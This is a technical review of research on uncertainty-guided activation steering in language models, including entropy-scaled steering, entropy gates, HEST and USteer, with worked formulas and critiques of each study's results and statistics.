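The test covered only Llama-2-7B, so it could help explain that model's losses but not why Mistral does better. Obule suggests that Mistral benefits because steering concentrates on its uncertain tokens. To support this, the thesis would have to show that Mistral's uncertainty signals identify wrong tokens more accurately than Llama-2-7B's, but it doesn't test this.

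### How a weak signal could do harm

A signal unrelated to errors would in effect make the steering strength vary at random. Obule found that at the default setting, the average strength at layers 26 and 29 was about the same as under static steering, or lower, but the strength at individual tokens varied widely. Obule argues that this variation weakens useful steering, and in the thesis summary calls the result a "noise-dominated regime".

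Random variation in steering strength can make steering less effective, even if the average strength stays the same, when each increase in strength helps less than the one before. Suppose steering at strength s improves the correct answer's score by s − s² at each token. A constant strength of 0.15 then adds 0.128 per token. If half the tokens get 0 and the other half get 0.30, the average strength is still 0.15, but the average improvement falls to 0.105.

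Obule also examined how the answer scores changed for the monkey question. Llama-2-7B originally chose the incorrect answer about human language. Static steering changed the choice by lowering that answer's log-probability and slightly raising the correct one's. Scaling by entropy also changed the choice, but with smaller shifts. This matches the idea that scaling weakens steering, although Obule notes that it is only one question.

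### Results that don't fit the formulas

Obule's explanation becomes less convincing when checked against the thesis's published formulas and scores. The checks below use only this published material, but they are not in the thesis.

The three versions of the maximum rule scored 0.409 to 0.410 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.430 for static steering. Weaker steering can't explain these losses, because the rule never gives a token less than α. Too much steering isn't an obvious cause either, because with α at 0.15 the rule keeps every strength between 0.15 and 0.30, and a constant 0.4 at all eight layers did better than 0.15. Extra strength might hurt only when it is uneven or limited to the last two layers, but no run in the thesis separates these possibilities.

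The measured strengths are also inconsistent with what the three rules would normally produce. Obule reports that the distribution of α(t) at layers 26 and 29 was nearly the same whether α was 0.15 or 0.4, and concludes that uncertainty largely determines the strength whatever the value of α. But under the maximum rule, the strengths lie between 0.15 and 0.30 for the lower α and between 0.40 and 0.80 for the higher one, so the two ranges don't overlap. The multiplicative rule, if it preserves the mean, gives average strengths of 0.15 and 0.4. Under the additive rule, raising α from 0.15 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to every strength before clipping.

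If the measured strengths are right, the program probably did something other than what the formulas describe. The six static layers would then have had a strength of 0.4, and the last two an average of about 0.15 or less. The seven extra questions at 0.4 may have come only from avoiding too strong a setting in the last two layers, and not from using uncertainty. A static run with 0.4 in six layers and 0.15 in the other two would test this.

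The results for Mahalanobis distance raise a similar problem. According to the thesis's appendix, each answer has a single distance that applies to all its tokens. The multiplicative rule therefore gives every token in the answer the same α(t), and preserving the mean turns each α(t) back into α. For example, if α is 0.15 and the rule gives all five tokens of an answer a strength of 0.03, dividing each strength by the mean of 0.03 and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.15 for every token.

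This version should therefore reproduce static steering exactly, but on Llama-2-7B it scored 0.401, the lowest of the nine and about 24 questions below static steering. On Llama-2-13B it scored about 20 questions below static steering.

Centring doesn't resolve the discrepancy. Subtracting the mean from identical values leaves zero at every token, so preserving the mean would require dividing zero by zero. A program that treated the result as zero would not steer the last two layers, which could explain the low score. But under the additive and maximum rules, a value of zero also gives static steering, and both of those versions scored 0.410. Another chapter of the thesis treats the distance as a separate value for each token. If the program did the same, the appendix is wrong and this version would not have to match static steering.

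The nine versions of scaled steering differ a good deal in how much they steer and where, but their scores for Llama-2-7B all lie within 0.009 of each other and at least 0.020 below static steering. This suggests a common cause, which could be any difference between the scaled and static programs other than the steering strengths. For instance, static steering might act on both the question and the answer, while scaled steering acts only on the answer.

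Running the scaled program with the same strength at every token would show whether uncertainty explains the losses on Llama-2-7B. Obule describes static steering as the special case of constant scaling, so that run should score 0.430. If it scored about 0.41 instead, the losses would have little to do with uncertainty.

Even if the program passed that check, the experiment would still need a matched control that applies the same amount of steering without linking it to uncertainty. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests random steering as a method in its own right, switching a fixed-strength vector on at each token with probability p. For Obule's rules, a closer control would shuffle the strengths among the tokens of each answer, which would preserve their average and spread. If the shuffled version did as well as the original on Mistral, the five extra questions would not be evidence that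 entropy identifies the right tokens to steer.

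## Does uncertainty work better as a switch for when to steer?

Entropy gates have produced a few small gains, but there is little evidence that entropy itself caused them. In the most direct comparison, entropy gates changed a model's behaviour much less than gates that measured how far each token was from the target. In image captioning, a threshold that moved with entropy reduced the share of captions with invented objects by 1.5 percentage points, compared with a fixed threshold that steered equally often. None of these experiments measured how well a model recalls facts.

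### What a gate needs from entropy

A gate adds a factor m to the steering formula:

h̃ = h + m · αv

m is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. Gating avoids two problems with scaling. Small entropy values don't shrink the steering, because it depends only on whether they pass a threshold. The amount of steering is also easier to equalise between methods, since it is roughly the share of tokens steered (the budget). A percentile threshold sets that share almost directly. For example, the rule in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* combines gating and scaling, and with a threshold at the 80th percentile it would steer about one reasoning step in five.

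An entropy gate could help by finding tokens that are likely to be wrong, but at Obule's token-level AUROC of 0.517, entropy identifies them only slightly better than chance. If entropies are normally distributed, a gate that steers 20% of the right tokens would steer only about 22% of the wrong ones. With the more generous estimate of 0.585, it would steer about 30% of the wrong ones.

Entropy could also be used to find positions where a small edit can change which token is most likely, even if it doesn't detect errors. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and steering adds 0.5 to the second one's logit. Before renormalization, the second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.66, which makes it more likely than the first. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.01, the same edit would raise the second token's weight only to 0.016, and the first would remain far more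 likely.

### The one-step lag

The entropy of the next-token distribution can be computed only after the last layer has run, which is too late to edit a middle layer in the same pass. A gate limited to one pass per token therefore has to use the entropy from the previous pass.

Suppose a model has written "The telephone was invented by" and splits its probability between two surnames. The entropy is available only after the pass is over, when the program picks a surname. The gate then opens in the next pass, when the model processes that surname. Steering can still influence the rest of the sentence, but not the choice of inventor.

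Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, measured how quickly entropy falls after such a choice. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, and looked at tokens with an entropy above 1 nat. The median entropy of these tokens was 1.23 nats on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 1.44 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One token later, the median was 0.075 nats on MATH-500 and 0.048 on GSM8K. On this kind of text, a lagged gate would mostly steer where the model is already almost certain.

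Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST) avoids the lag by running the uncertain token again. If a pass ends with high entropy, the program deletes what the model has stored for that position, repeats the pass with an edited hidden state and picks the next token from the new distribution. Each steered token requires one extra pass, plus the computation of the edit. The added computation is small if the gate rarely opens, and HEST steered a median of 0.8% to 3.0% of the tokens in a solution.

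### Entropy gates compared with a random gate

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared gates that differ only in which tokens they steer. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B at the 16th layer. For each model and target, every gate used the same steering vector and strength. The targets were less toxic, more fearful and sadder text, so the experiment doesn't test factual accuracy.

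The researchers adjusted each gate on separate prompts until it steered a chosen share of tokens. On the test prompts, the actual shares stayed within 4 percentage points of the intended ones. The main gates were:

- high entropy, which steers when the previous pass ended with high entropy
- rise in entropy, which steers when entropy has gone up relative to the token before
- random, which steers each token with a fixed probability, as in *A Coin Flip Per Token*
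- Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), which steers the tokens whose hidden states point least toward the target
- Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), which also takes recent tokens into account.

The two entropy gates use the selection rule from Sparse Inference-time Alignment, which also uses a trained scorer and several sampled continuations. The experiment tests only that rule.

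CLABS computes a probability of steering for each token:

p(t) = p₀ + 1.0 · e(t) + 0.2 · ē(t)

The error e(t) is how far the token's alignment with the target falls short of a chosen level, in standard deviations. The average ē(t) covers roughly the last five tokens, and the researchers set p₀ to meet the budget. The program limits p(t) to between 0 and 1. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current error is 0.3. If the error was also 0.3 for recent tokens, p(t) is 0.46. If the error has been alternating between 0.3 and −0.3, ē(t) is only about 0.03 and p(t) is 0.41. At these settings, including the average of recent errors makes a fairly small difference.

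Eshraghi and colleagues found that the entropy gates fell furthest behind at the smallest budgets, when few tokens could be steered. At those budgets, CFP and CLABS moved the text two to three times as far toward the target as the entropy gates or the random gate did, according to toxicity and emotion classifiers. The gates' results converged at larger budgets, as they must when nearly every token is steered.

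A separate experiment on Gemma compared CLABS with random steering, which steers at a constant probability, with half of the tokens steered. The toxicity score fell by 0.24 with CLABS and by 0.12 with random steering. It fell by 0.21 with CLABS without the memory term, so most of the advantage came from using the current token.

The researchers also checked whether steering made the models less useful. They gave Gemma 200 everyday instructions while steering it away from toxicity, and GPT-5 mini compared each answer with the unsteered one. A win rate above 50% means GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answers more often.

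| Gate | Win rate, 20% of tokens steered | Win rate, 50% steered | Win rate, 80% steered | Perplexity, 20% steered | Perplexity, 50% steered | Perplexity, 80% steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 58.6% | 54.0% | 47.1% | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Rise in entropy | 52.1% | 50.8% | 44.3% | 25.1 | 29.4 | 38.7 |
| Random | 51.0% | 50.1% | 43.5% | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| CFP | 53.0% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
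| CLABS | 52.5% | 56.2% | 51.0% | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered. The high-entropy gate raised it slightly less than the random gate did in this case. Across four combinations of model and target, three budgets and two judge models, the high-entropy gate had a higher win rate than the random gate in 20 of 24 comparisons. It also had lower perplexity in all 12 perplexity comparisons. The differences in perplexity are smaller than the reported standard deviations, but their consistency suggests a real effect.

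That effect doesn't necessarily make entropy a good guide to where steering is useful, since a gate that changes behaviour less would also tend to do less damage. Eshraghi and colleagues explain the 58.6% win rate this way because the high-entropy gate had one of the weakest effects on toxicity at small budgets.

Entropy may also work better for factual errors than this result suggests, because factual errors are at least weakly linked to next-token uncertainty, while fear and toxicity have no obvious link to it. The entropy gates also lagged by one step, while CFP and CLABS used the current hidden state. For factual errors, the closest counterpart to CFP would be a gate controlled by a trained correctness probe rather than by entropy.

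Equal numbers of steered tokens also don't guarantee equal edits. The program caps a hidden state's component along the steering vector at 40. For fear on Gemma, the steering strength was 30. Ignoring a separate rescaling step, a token that starts at 5 moves by the full 30, while one that starts at 25 moves by only 15. CFP and CLABS tend to select tokens that start low, so part of their advantage could come from larger edits.

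### A threshold that moves with entropy

Models that take images as well as text often describe objects that aren't in the picture. In *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these errors by adding entropy to an existing gate. Their abbreviation for the method, EGDR, also stands for another method, Entropy-Gated Density Routing.

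Their steering vector comes from the difference between hidden states when the model sees an image and when the image is masked. They remove the part of this difference that reflects the model's language habits. The existing gate then computes a risk score for the current hidden state,

R = −cos(h, v)

which is higher when the hidden state points further away from the steering vector. The gate opens when R exceeds a threshold τ. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main model in the study, τ was −0.094, the 80th percentile of the risk scores on questions that the model answered correctly.

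In a preliminary analysis, the researchers measured entropy as a share of its maximum. When the model gave a short answer, the middle 80% of values lay between 0.008 and 0.059. During long captions, 71.6% of steps were above 0.059. They concluded that a fixed threshold ignores a useful signal. The analysis shows that entropy varies, but not that it is higher when the model invents an object. A caption can continue in more ways than a yes-or-no answer, so its entropy should be higher even if every detail is right.

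The new rule lowers the threshold after an uncertain step:

τ(t) = τ − w · ê(t) · |τ|

Here ê(t) is the previous step's entropy, rescaled so that 0.008 becomes 0 and 0.059 becomes 1, with values outside that range clipped to 0 or 1. The weight w is 0.5. If the previous entropy was 0.03, ê is 0.43 and the threshold falls to −0.114. If it was 0.059 or more, the threshold falls to −0.141. A token with a risk of −0.12 is steered only in the second case. Since entropy is above 0.059 at most caption steps, the rule mostly switches between two thresholds.

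The absolute value matters because τ is negative. Multiplying τ itself by 1 − w · ê would raise it to −0.047 at high entropy, making uncertain tokens harder to steer.

Alvi and colleagues tested the entropy rule on captions of up to 512 tokens. They also ran a control in which a lower fixed threshold triggered steering about as often.

| Gate | Steps steered | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of object mentions |
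|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Lower fixed threshold | 58.2% | 30.5% | 14.0% |
| Entropy rule, w = 0.25 | 38.1% | 30.5% | 13.9% |
| Entropy rule, w = 0.5 | 58.0% | 29.0% | 13.6% |
| Entropy rule, w = 1 | 71.3% | 29.5% | 13.8% |

The share of captions with invented objects fell by 24 points, and fixed-threshold steering accounts for 21 of them. Steering more often accounts for another 1.5 points, and entropy might explain the remaining 1.5. The version with a weight of 0.25 is further evidence for entropy, because it matched the lower fixed threshold while steering 38.1% of steps instead of 58.2%. Shorter captions probably don't explain the gain over the original fixed threshold, since captions averaged 88.4 words with that threshold and 87.6 with the entropy rule.

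These differences are small, and Alvi and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals. The figures may also be less precise than they appear. The paper describes averages over ten sets of 500 images, which could be any multiple of 0.02 percentage points, but every LLaVA-1.5 figure for captions with an invented object is a multiple of 0.5. This suggests coarse rounding or a smaller sample, and either would make a difference of 1.5 points less certain.

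The control rules out the number of steered steps as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the entropy rule alternates between two thresholds while the control always uses one. Shuffling the entropies among the steps would show whether alternating thresholds is enough to produce the gain.

In two other comparisons from the study, the entropy rule's gains could come from extra steering rather than from using entropy, because the fixed threshold wasn't adjusted to steer equally often. The entropy rule's advantage over the original fixed threshold grew from 0.5 points in captions of up to 64 tokens to 3.0 points at 512 tokens. On a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the entropy rule reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 26.0% to 24.5%.

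On yes-or-no questions about objects, the choice of layer had a much larger effect than the choice of gate. On calibration questions, the model's F1 score, which balances missed objects against false ones, was 88.6 with steering at layer 30 and 72.4 at layer 31. In the main test, the entropy rule and the fixed threshold differed by at most 0.02 points, as expected, because the first token has no earlier entropy and both gates treat it identically.

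### Entropy as an upper limit

*Steer Where It Matters* also works on image descriptions, but uses entropy only to limit the steering strength. The strength depends on how much the next-token distribution changes when the image is removed, up to that limit. If the change gives a strength of 1.2 and the limit is 0.5, the token gets 0.5. If the change gives 0.2, the token gets 0.2, however high the entropy is. Words such as "the" can therefore have high entropy without receiving much steering.

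This design separates whether the image matters from whether the model is uncertain, which seems sensible, but the experiments don't test the entropy part on its own. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing constant steering strength with the full adaptive rule reduced the hallucination rate from 28.1% to 19.7% on AMBER, an image-description benchmark, and raised coverage of the images' contents from 44.5% to 51.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 20.0% to 16.7%.

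The paper's comparison introduces the image-based strength and the limit together, and the paper doesn't report matching the total amount of steering. According to its implementation details, the default limit uses a "margin-based" measure of confidence rather than entropy. The gains are evidence for choosing the strength token by token, and they probably come from the image comparison.

The method is also slower than the entropy rule that Alvi and colleagues tested. It needs one pass with the image and one without, which raised the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds, while the entropy rule added about 2%. Even two passes may not avoid the lag, because the steering strength is available only after both have finished. Steering the same token would then seem to need a third pass.

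### Steering again at the uncertain token

HEST removes the lag, so it is a better test of whether high-entropy tokens are good places to steer. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to rank hidden states by next-token entropy, and HEST uses the probe to move the hidden state toward those that usually come with low entropy. They tested HEST on the final answers to mathematics problems, which depend more on reasoning than on factual recall.

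HEST improved accuracy in five of six combinations of three models and two problem sets, by 0.23 to 1.80 percentage points. Across all six, it corrected 88 wrong answers and made 63 correct answers wrong. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.050, but the test treats the six results as independent even though the models answered the same problems.

The best result came from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the size of the edit using this model's results on the same two problem sets, so its gains are probably inflated. They kept that size for the other two models, where HEST corrected 49 wrong answers and made 40 correct ones wrong, a net gain of nine out of more than 3,600 answers that could easily be chance.

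They also compared HEST with a constant vector at every token, which reduced accuracy in all six combinations, by up to 12.6 points. This says little about the gate, because on the small Qwen model the constant vector was about five times as large as a typical HEST edit. A fairer comparison on that model kept the probe's direction and the size of the edit the same but changed where the edit went:

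| Tokens steered | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.2% |
| High entropy | 76.0% |
| Every token | 74.0% |
| Start of each reasoning step | 73.8% |

The last rule steered about as many tokens as HEST, so steering fewer tokens doesn't by itself explain the gain. Only 8.2% of the high-entropy tokens came at the start of a step. But the comparison is with one particular kind of token, not a random gate. The difference is only 11 problems, on a set the researchers had also used to choose the size of the edit.

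In one of the corrected solutions, the entropy rose above 1 nat at only three of 189 tokens. The first came where the model stated which angle of a triangle was the right angle. Without steering, it chose the wrong one and concluded that the sine of angle T was 1. With steering, it named a different angle and eventually reached the correct answer, √21/5.

Most corrections were less direct, and the first token to change was usually a choice of wording. Reversing the direction of the edit still raised accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.15 on GSM8K. A constant direction, scaled to the same size and applied only at high-entropy tokens, matched HEST on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K. These results fit the idea that entropy identifies places where a solution can easily take another course, not only those where the model is about to make a mistake.

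Steering can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. HEST reduced accuracy by 1.39 points on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems than MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, 34% of the unsteered solutions had at least 25 high-entropy tokens, compared with 9% on MATH-500. Among OlympiadBench problems with 11 to 24 high-entropy tokens, HEST made 22% of the originally correct answers wrong.

Switching to a different line of reasoning may help less with factual questions than with mathematics. It can still lead to the answer in a derivation, but it can't supply a fact that the model doesn't store.

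## Does steering a model toward lower uncertainty make it more accurate?

USteer, a method from Qualcomm AI Research that steers models toward lower uncertainty, raised accuracy in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Most gains were small, and the researchers may have tuned the steering strength on the same questions they used for scoring. There is also little evidence that lower uncertainty itself produced the gains. In other experiments, steering changed a model's uncertainty on tasks with no right answer.

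### How USteer finds a direction

*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* introduced USteer, which gets its direction from the gradient of a confidence score. The gradient is a vector that gives, for each entry of the hidden state, how quickly the score rises as that entry increases. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

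At each steered layer, the program normalises the hidden state x to get z, as in the logit lens, and finds the token with the highest logit. If w is that token's row in the output matrix, the score is

g(z) = (w · z)² / |z|²

This equals the squared length of w times the squared cosine of the angle between z and w. For a given token, it is highest when the hidden state points along the token's output vector.

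Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, had already used an unsquared version of this score, averaged over all tokens, to detect wrong answers. They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B on CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The score's AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for perplexity.

The gradient of the score is

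∇g = (2(w · z) / |z|²) · (w − ((w · z) / |z|²) z)

The last bracket is w without its component along z. A step in this direction turns the hidden state toward w and barely lengthens it. The program uses the chain rule to convert the gradient into one for x, the state before normalisation, and then takes a single step of length α:

x̃ = x + α · ∇g / |∇g|

Suppose there are only two tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ignore the normalisation. A hidden state of (3, 2) gives the first token a probability of 0.73 and a score of 0.69. With α = 0.5, the state moves to (3.28, 1.58), which raises the probability to 0.84 and the score to 0.81.

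Dividing the gradient by its length makes every steering step equally long, so uncertainty sets only the direction of the step. USteer computes the score at the layer it edits, so it also avoids the one-step lag of entropy gates. It raised the time per token from 12.5 to 12.8 milliseconds on Llama-3.2-1B and from 21.5 to 22.8 milliseconds on Qwen-2.5-3B.

### How favouring the top token can change an answer

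The main tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If USteer only sharpened the final distribution, the most likely token would stay the same and so would every answer. Any changed answer must therefore first differ at a point where steering changed which token was most likely.

The ranking can change because USteer boosts the top token of an intermediate layer, which isn't always the token the model would otherwise output. Suppose the second-to-last layer ranks "should" slightly above "must", and the last layer would normally reverse that order. Steering at the second-to-last layer may strengthen "should" enough that it remains the top token.

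The ranking can even change within the steered layer. In a toy model with output vectors (1, 0) and (2, −1), a hidden state of (3, 4) gives logits of 3 and 2, which favours the first token. A step of length 1 along the gradient moves the hidden state to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the logits to 3.8 and 4.2, so the second token now ranks first.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so changing one word could redirect the rest. In an example from the paper, the question asks why someone who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. Without steering, the model began "The answer must be a reason for getting a pet" and chose "kennel". With USteer, it began "The answer should be that the person wanted both pets" and chose the correct option, "one choice for pet". The responses first differ at "must" and "should", words unrelated to the topic of the question.

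### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested USteer on CSQA, StrategyQA, GSM8K and AQuA. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and AQuA has multiple-choice mathematics problems. These datasets mostly test reasoning, although wrong facts can cause errors on CSQA and StrategyQA.

They compared USteer with inference-time intervention (ITI), DoLa and TruthX. DoLa changes the output probabilities by contrasting the last layer's distribution with an earlier layer's. TruthX extends static truthfulness edits from attention heads to all hidden states. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the changes as numbers of questions.

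| Model and method | CSQA (1,221 questions) | StrategyQA (229) | GSM8K (1,319) | AQuA (254) | Net gain in right answers, out of 3,023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, unsteered | 50.94 | 58.52 | 34.19 | 37.80 | – |
| DoLa | 51.19 | 60.70 | 36.39 | 31.50 | 21 |
| ITI | 54.46 | 59.39 | 35.56 | 37.80 | 63 |
| TruthX | 53.07 | 61.57 | 34.87 | 36.22 | 38 |
| USteer | 54.05 | 63.32 | 36.24 | 39.37 | 80 |
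| Qwen-2.5-3B, unsteered | 77.72 | 68.56 | 79.91 | 54.72 | – |
| DoLa | 78.54 | 66.81 | 78.85 | 54.72 | −8 |
| ITI | 77.72 | 68.12 | 80.89 | 57.09 | 18 |
| TruthX | 78.62 | 67.25 | 80.06 | 55.12 | 11 |
| USteer | 79.20 | 70.74 | 80.97 | 55.12 | 38 |

USteer was the only method that improved every result in the table. Its largest gain was on StrategyQA, where accuracy rose from 58.52% to 63.32%, or 11 more correct answers. On AQuA with Qwen, it got one more question right than the unsteered model.

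The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±6 points on StrategyQA and AQuA and ±2 to 3 points on the larger datasets, and concludes that they are too wide to support firm claims of statistical significance for greedy decoding. These intervals treat each method separately, but all the methods answer the same questions, so a paired comparison could be more sensitive. The paper reports only net gains, while a paired test also depends on how many answers USteer corrected and how many it spoiled. For example, a net gain of 11 answers on StrategyQA would give a sign-test p-value of 0.001 if USteer corrected 11 and spoiled none, but about 0.16 if it corrected 31 and spoiled 20.

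USteer also improved larger models, though by fewer questions:

| Model | Right answers, unsteered | Right answers, USteer | Net gain | Net gain as a share of unsteered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,303 | 1,383 | 80 | 4.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2,299 | 2,337 | 38 | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 2,595 | 2,620 | 25 | 5.8% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 2,679 | 2,691 | 12 | 3.5% |

The gains seem to shrink mostly because the larger models make fewer errors. On Qwen-3-32B, USteer got one more StrategyQA question right and the same number of AQuA questions. On Qwen-2.5-14B, USteer had the best scores on CSQA and AQuA, but ITI got one more question right on StrategyQA and DoLa got six more right on GSM8K. The AQuA scores for ITI and TruthX on this model don't match any whole number of right answers out of 254, so that comparison may contain a reporting error.

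### How the researchers chose the steering strength

The researchers tuned α separately for each dataset, mostly by trying nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. They say they did this on "a validation set", but they also scored CSQA and AQuA on their validation questions and StrategyQA on its development set. They never say that the tuning questions were separate from the scored ones.

If the researchers chose the steering strength on the same questions they used for scoring, some of the gain would come from picking the luckiest strength. Suppose steering has no real benefit and randomly switches 25 of the 229 StrategyQA answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The net change would average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 questions, but the best of nine independent tries would show an average gain of about seven questions. Neighbouring strengths probably change many of the same answers, so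 the effect of luck would be smaller than this. GSM8K is less exposed to this problem because the researchers scored it on its test set, where USteer raised the number of correct answers by 27 on Llama and 14 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

The steering strengths chosen for Llama-3.2-1B ranged from 0.03 on AQuA to 0.3 on GSM8K. A system that receives mixed questions would need either one strength for all of them or a way to recognise each kind. But the paper reports that a broad range of strengths gave higher accuracy than no steering on CSQA and GSM8K, so those gains are less likely to be due to lucky tuning. Accuracy began to fall at a strength of 0.5.

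The evidence that USteer works at any depth is weaker. The researchers steered the lower, middle or upper layers of Qwen-2.5-3B on StrategyQA and reported the best accuracy among nine steering strengths for each group of layers. The model answered one more question correctly with the lower layers steered than with no steering, and two more with the middle or upper layers steered.

### Whether better detection leads to larger gains

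If USteer works because its score identifies likely errors, it should help most where the score best separates right answers from wrong ones. The table lists the paper's AUROCs for the last layer and the two before it, in that order, with USteer's gain in percentage points.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-1B, AUROC | Gain | Qwen-2.5-3B, AUROC | Gain | Qwen-2.5-14B, AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
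| GSM8K | 0.749, 0.692, 0.653 | 2.1 | 0.754, 0.753, 0.659 | 1.1 | 0.712, 0.743, 0.628 | 0.2 |
| CSQA | 0.608, 0.565, 0.553 | 3.1 | 0.628, 0.589, 0.576 | 1.5 | 0.691, 0.687, 0.655 | 0.8 |
| StrategyQA | 0.523, 0.508, 0.516 | 4.8 | 0.613, 0.552, 0.571 | 2.2 | 0.746, 0.737, 0.677 | 3.1 |
| AQuA | 0.503, 0.529, 0.538 | 1.6 | 0.765, 0.696, 0.623 | 0.4 | 0.756, 0.779, 0.629 | 2.0 |

On Llama, the largest gain came on StrategyQA, where the uncertainty score was close to chance at detecting errors at all three layers. On Qwen-2.5-3B, ranking the datasets by gain gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by the last layer's AUROC. On the 14B model, however, the two largest gains came where the AUROC was highest. Some datasets gained only a few questions, so these orderings are partly chance, but they give little support to the idea that USteer works because it detects errors.

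A weak detector could still provide a useful steering direction. The detector compares different answers, while the gradient only gives the change to one hidden state that would raise that state's score. USteer may help by preserving good intermediate-layer predictions that the last layer would otherwise override, an effect the AUROCs don't measure.

The researchers also replaced the confidence score with the probability of the top token, which is the most direct way to target uncertainty in the next-token distribution. On Qwen-2.5-3B, this version helped least, gaining only 13 questions across the four datasets. The standard score gained 38, and a third score, based on how far the hidden state is from the point where another token would become the most likely, gained 30. The paper attributes the smaller gain from token probability to weaker error detection.

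### Gains among the least confident answers

The paper's best evidence that uncertainty matters is that USteer raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy most on the answers with the lowest average token probability. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points overall, by 6.7 points among the least confident quarter of answers, and by 14.4 points among the least confident 5%, or 22 more right answers out of about 153.

But methods that ignore uncertainty also gained most in the lowest 5%, where ITI and TruthX each gained 9.8 points and DoLa gained 8.5. Static steering therefore achieved about two-thirds of USteer's improvement in that group, and USteer's lead over ITI is only seven questions.

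Low-confidence answers may simply be easier to change. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025) found that activation edits work best before a model has committed to a final answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, saw a similar pattern without steering. Entropy predicted which of MedGemma's answers would change when they rephrased the question, with an AUROC of 0.711.

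Changing answers at random can raise accuracy if most of them are wrong. Suppose 20% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are right, and a disturbance reverses one in five answers, whether right or wrong. This corrects 16% of all the answers and makes 4% wrong, so accuracy rises by 12 points. If 80% had been right, accuracy would have fallen by 12 points. The paper doesn't report the original accuracy of the low-confidence group, so it's unclear how much of the gain this could explain.

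The researchers acknowledge that USteer can be less effective on confident errors and may reinforce them. On Llama, USteer still got about 29 more questions right among the more confident three-quarters of answers, a gain of 1.3 points, so any harm there didn't outweigh the benefit. That group is too broad to show what happened to the most confident errors.

### Results when the program samples tokens

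Lowering a model's uncertainty can affect its accuracy when tokens are sampled at random. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.7 on 60% of questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. Sampling then gets 54% right. If steering doubles every log-odds (the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's), 0.7 becomes 0.84 and 0.3 becomes 0.16, and accuracy rises to 57%. Always choosing the more likely answer gets 60% right both before and after steering. Sharpening the distributions further in this way can bring sampled accuracy closer to 60% but not above it, because it doesn't change which answer is more likely.

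USteer sharpens the token distributions. The researchers sampled answers at several temperatures (higher temperatures make less likely tokens more common). At temperature 1, the program picked the most likely token 81.1% of the time with USteer and 77.6% without it. Across five runs, the average number of different answers to a question fell from 2.37 to 2.20.

On CSQA with Llama-3.2-1B, USteer raised accuracy at temperature 1 from 45.4% to 48.8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 without steering raised accuracy to 47.8% and the share of sampled tokens that were the model's most likely choice to 83.7%. Interpolating between these results suggests that sharpening the token distribution alone accounts for about 1.4 of USteer's 3.3 points. The rest would have to come from changes in how the model ranks tokens, as in greedy decoding, where USteer gained 3.1 points.

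USteer gained 2.0 to 3.3 points at each of the four temperatures, and the 95% confidence intervals with and without steering never overlap, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the gains. But the intervals cover only the variation among five sampling runs on the same questions. The concern about tuning remains, and the gains might not carry over to new questions.

### Changing uncertainty where no answer is right

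Steering can also raise uncertainty. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, tried this on language models playing a two-armed bandit, in which the model repeatedly presses one of two buttons and receives a random reward. The average reward differs between the buttons in some versions of the task and is the same in others.

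The researchers mainly tested Mixtral-8x7B and found that it committed to one button too early. In one test, the two buttons had average rewards of 99 and 101, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each button would need about 200 presses for the difference in averages to be twice its standard error, but the model often settled on the worse button after a few presses. It also settled on one button when both averages were 100.

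To build the steering vector, Rahn and colleagues recorded the hidden state before each decision and generated 25 responses to estimate the entropy of the choice. In this case, entropy measures uncertainty between the two buttons and not between tokens. The vector is a weighted average over runs k and steps t:

u = Σ H(k, t) · (h(k, t) − average h in run k) / Σ H(k, t)

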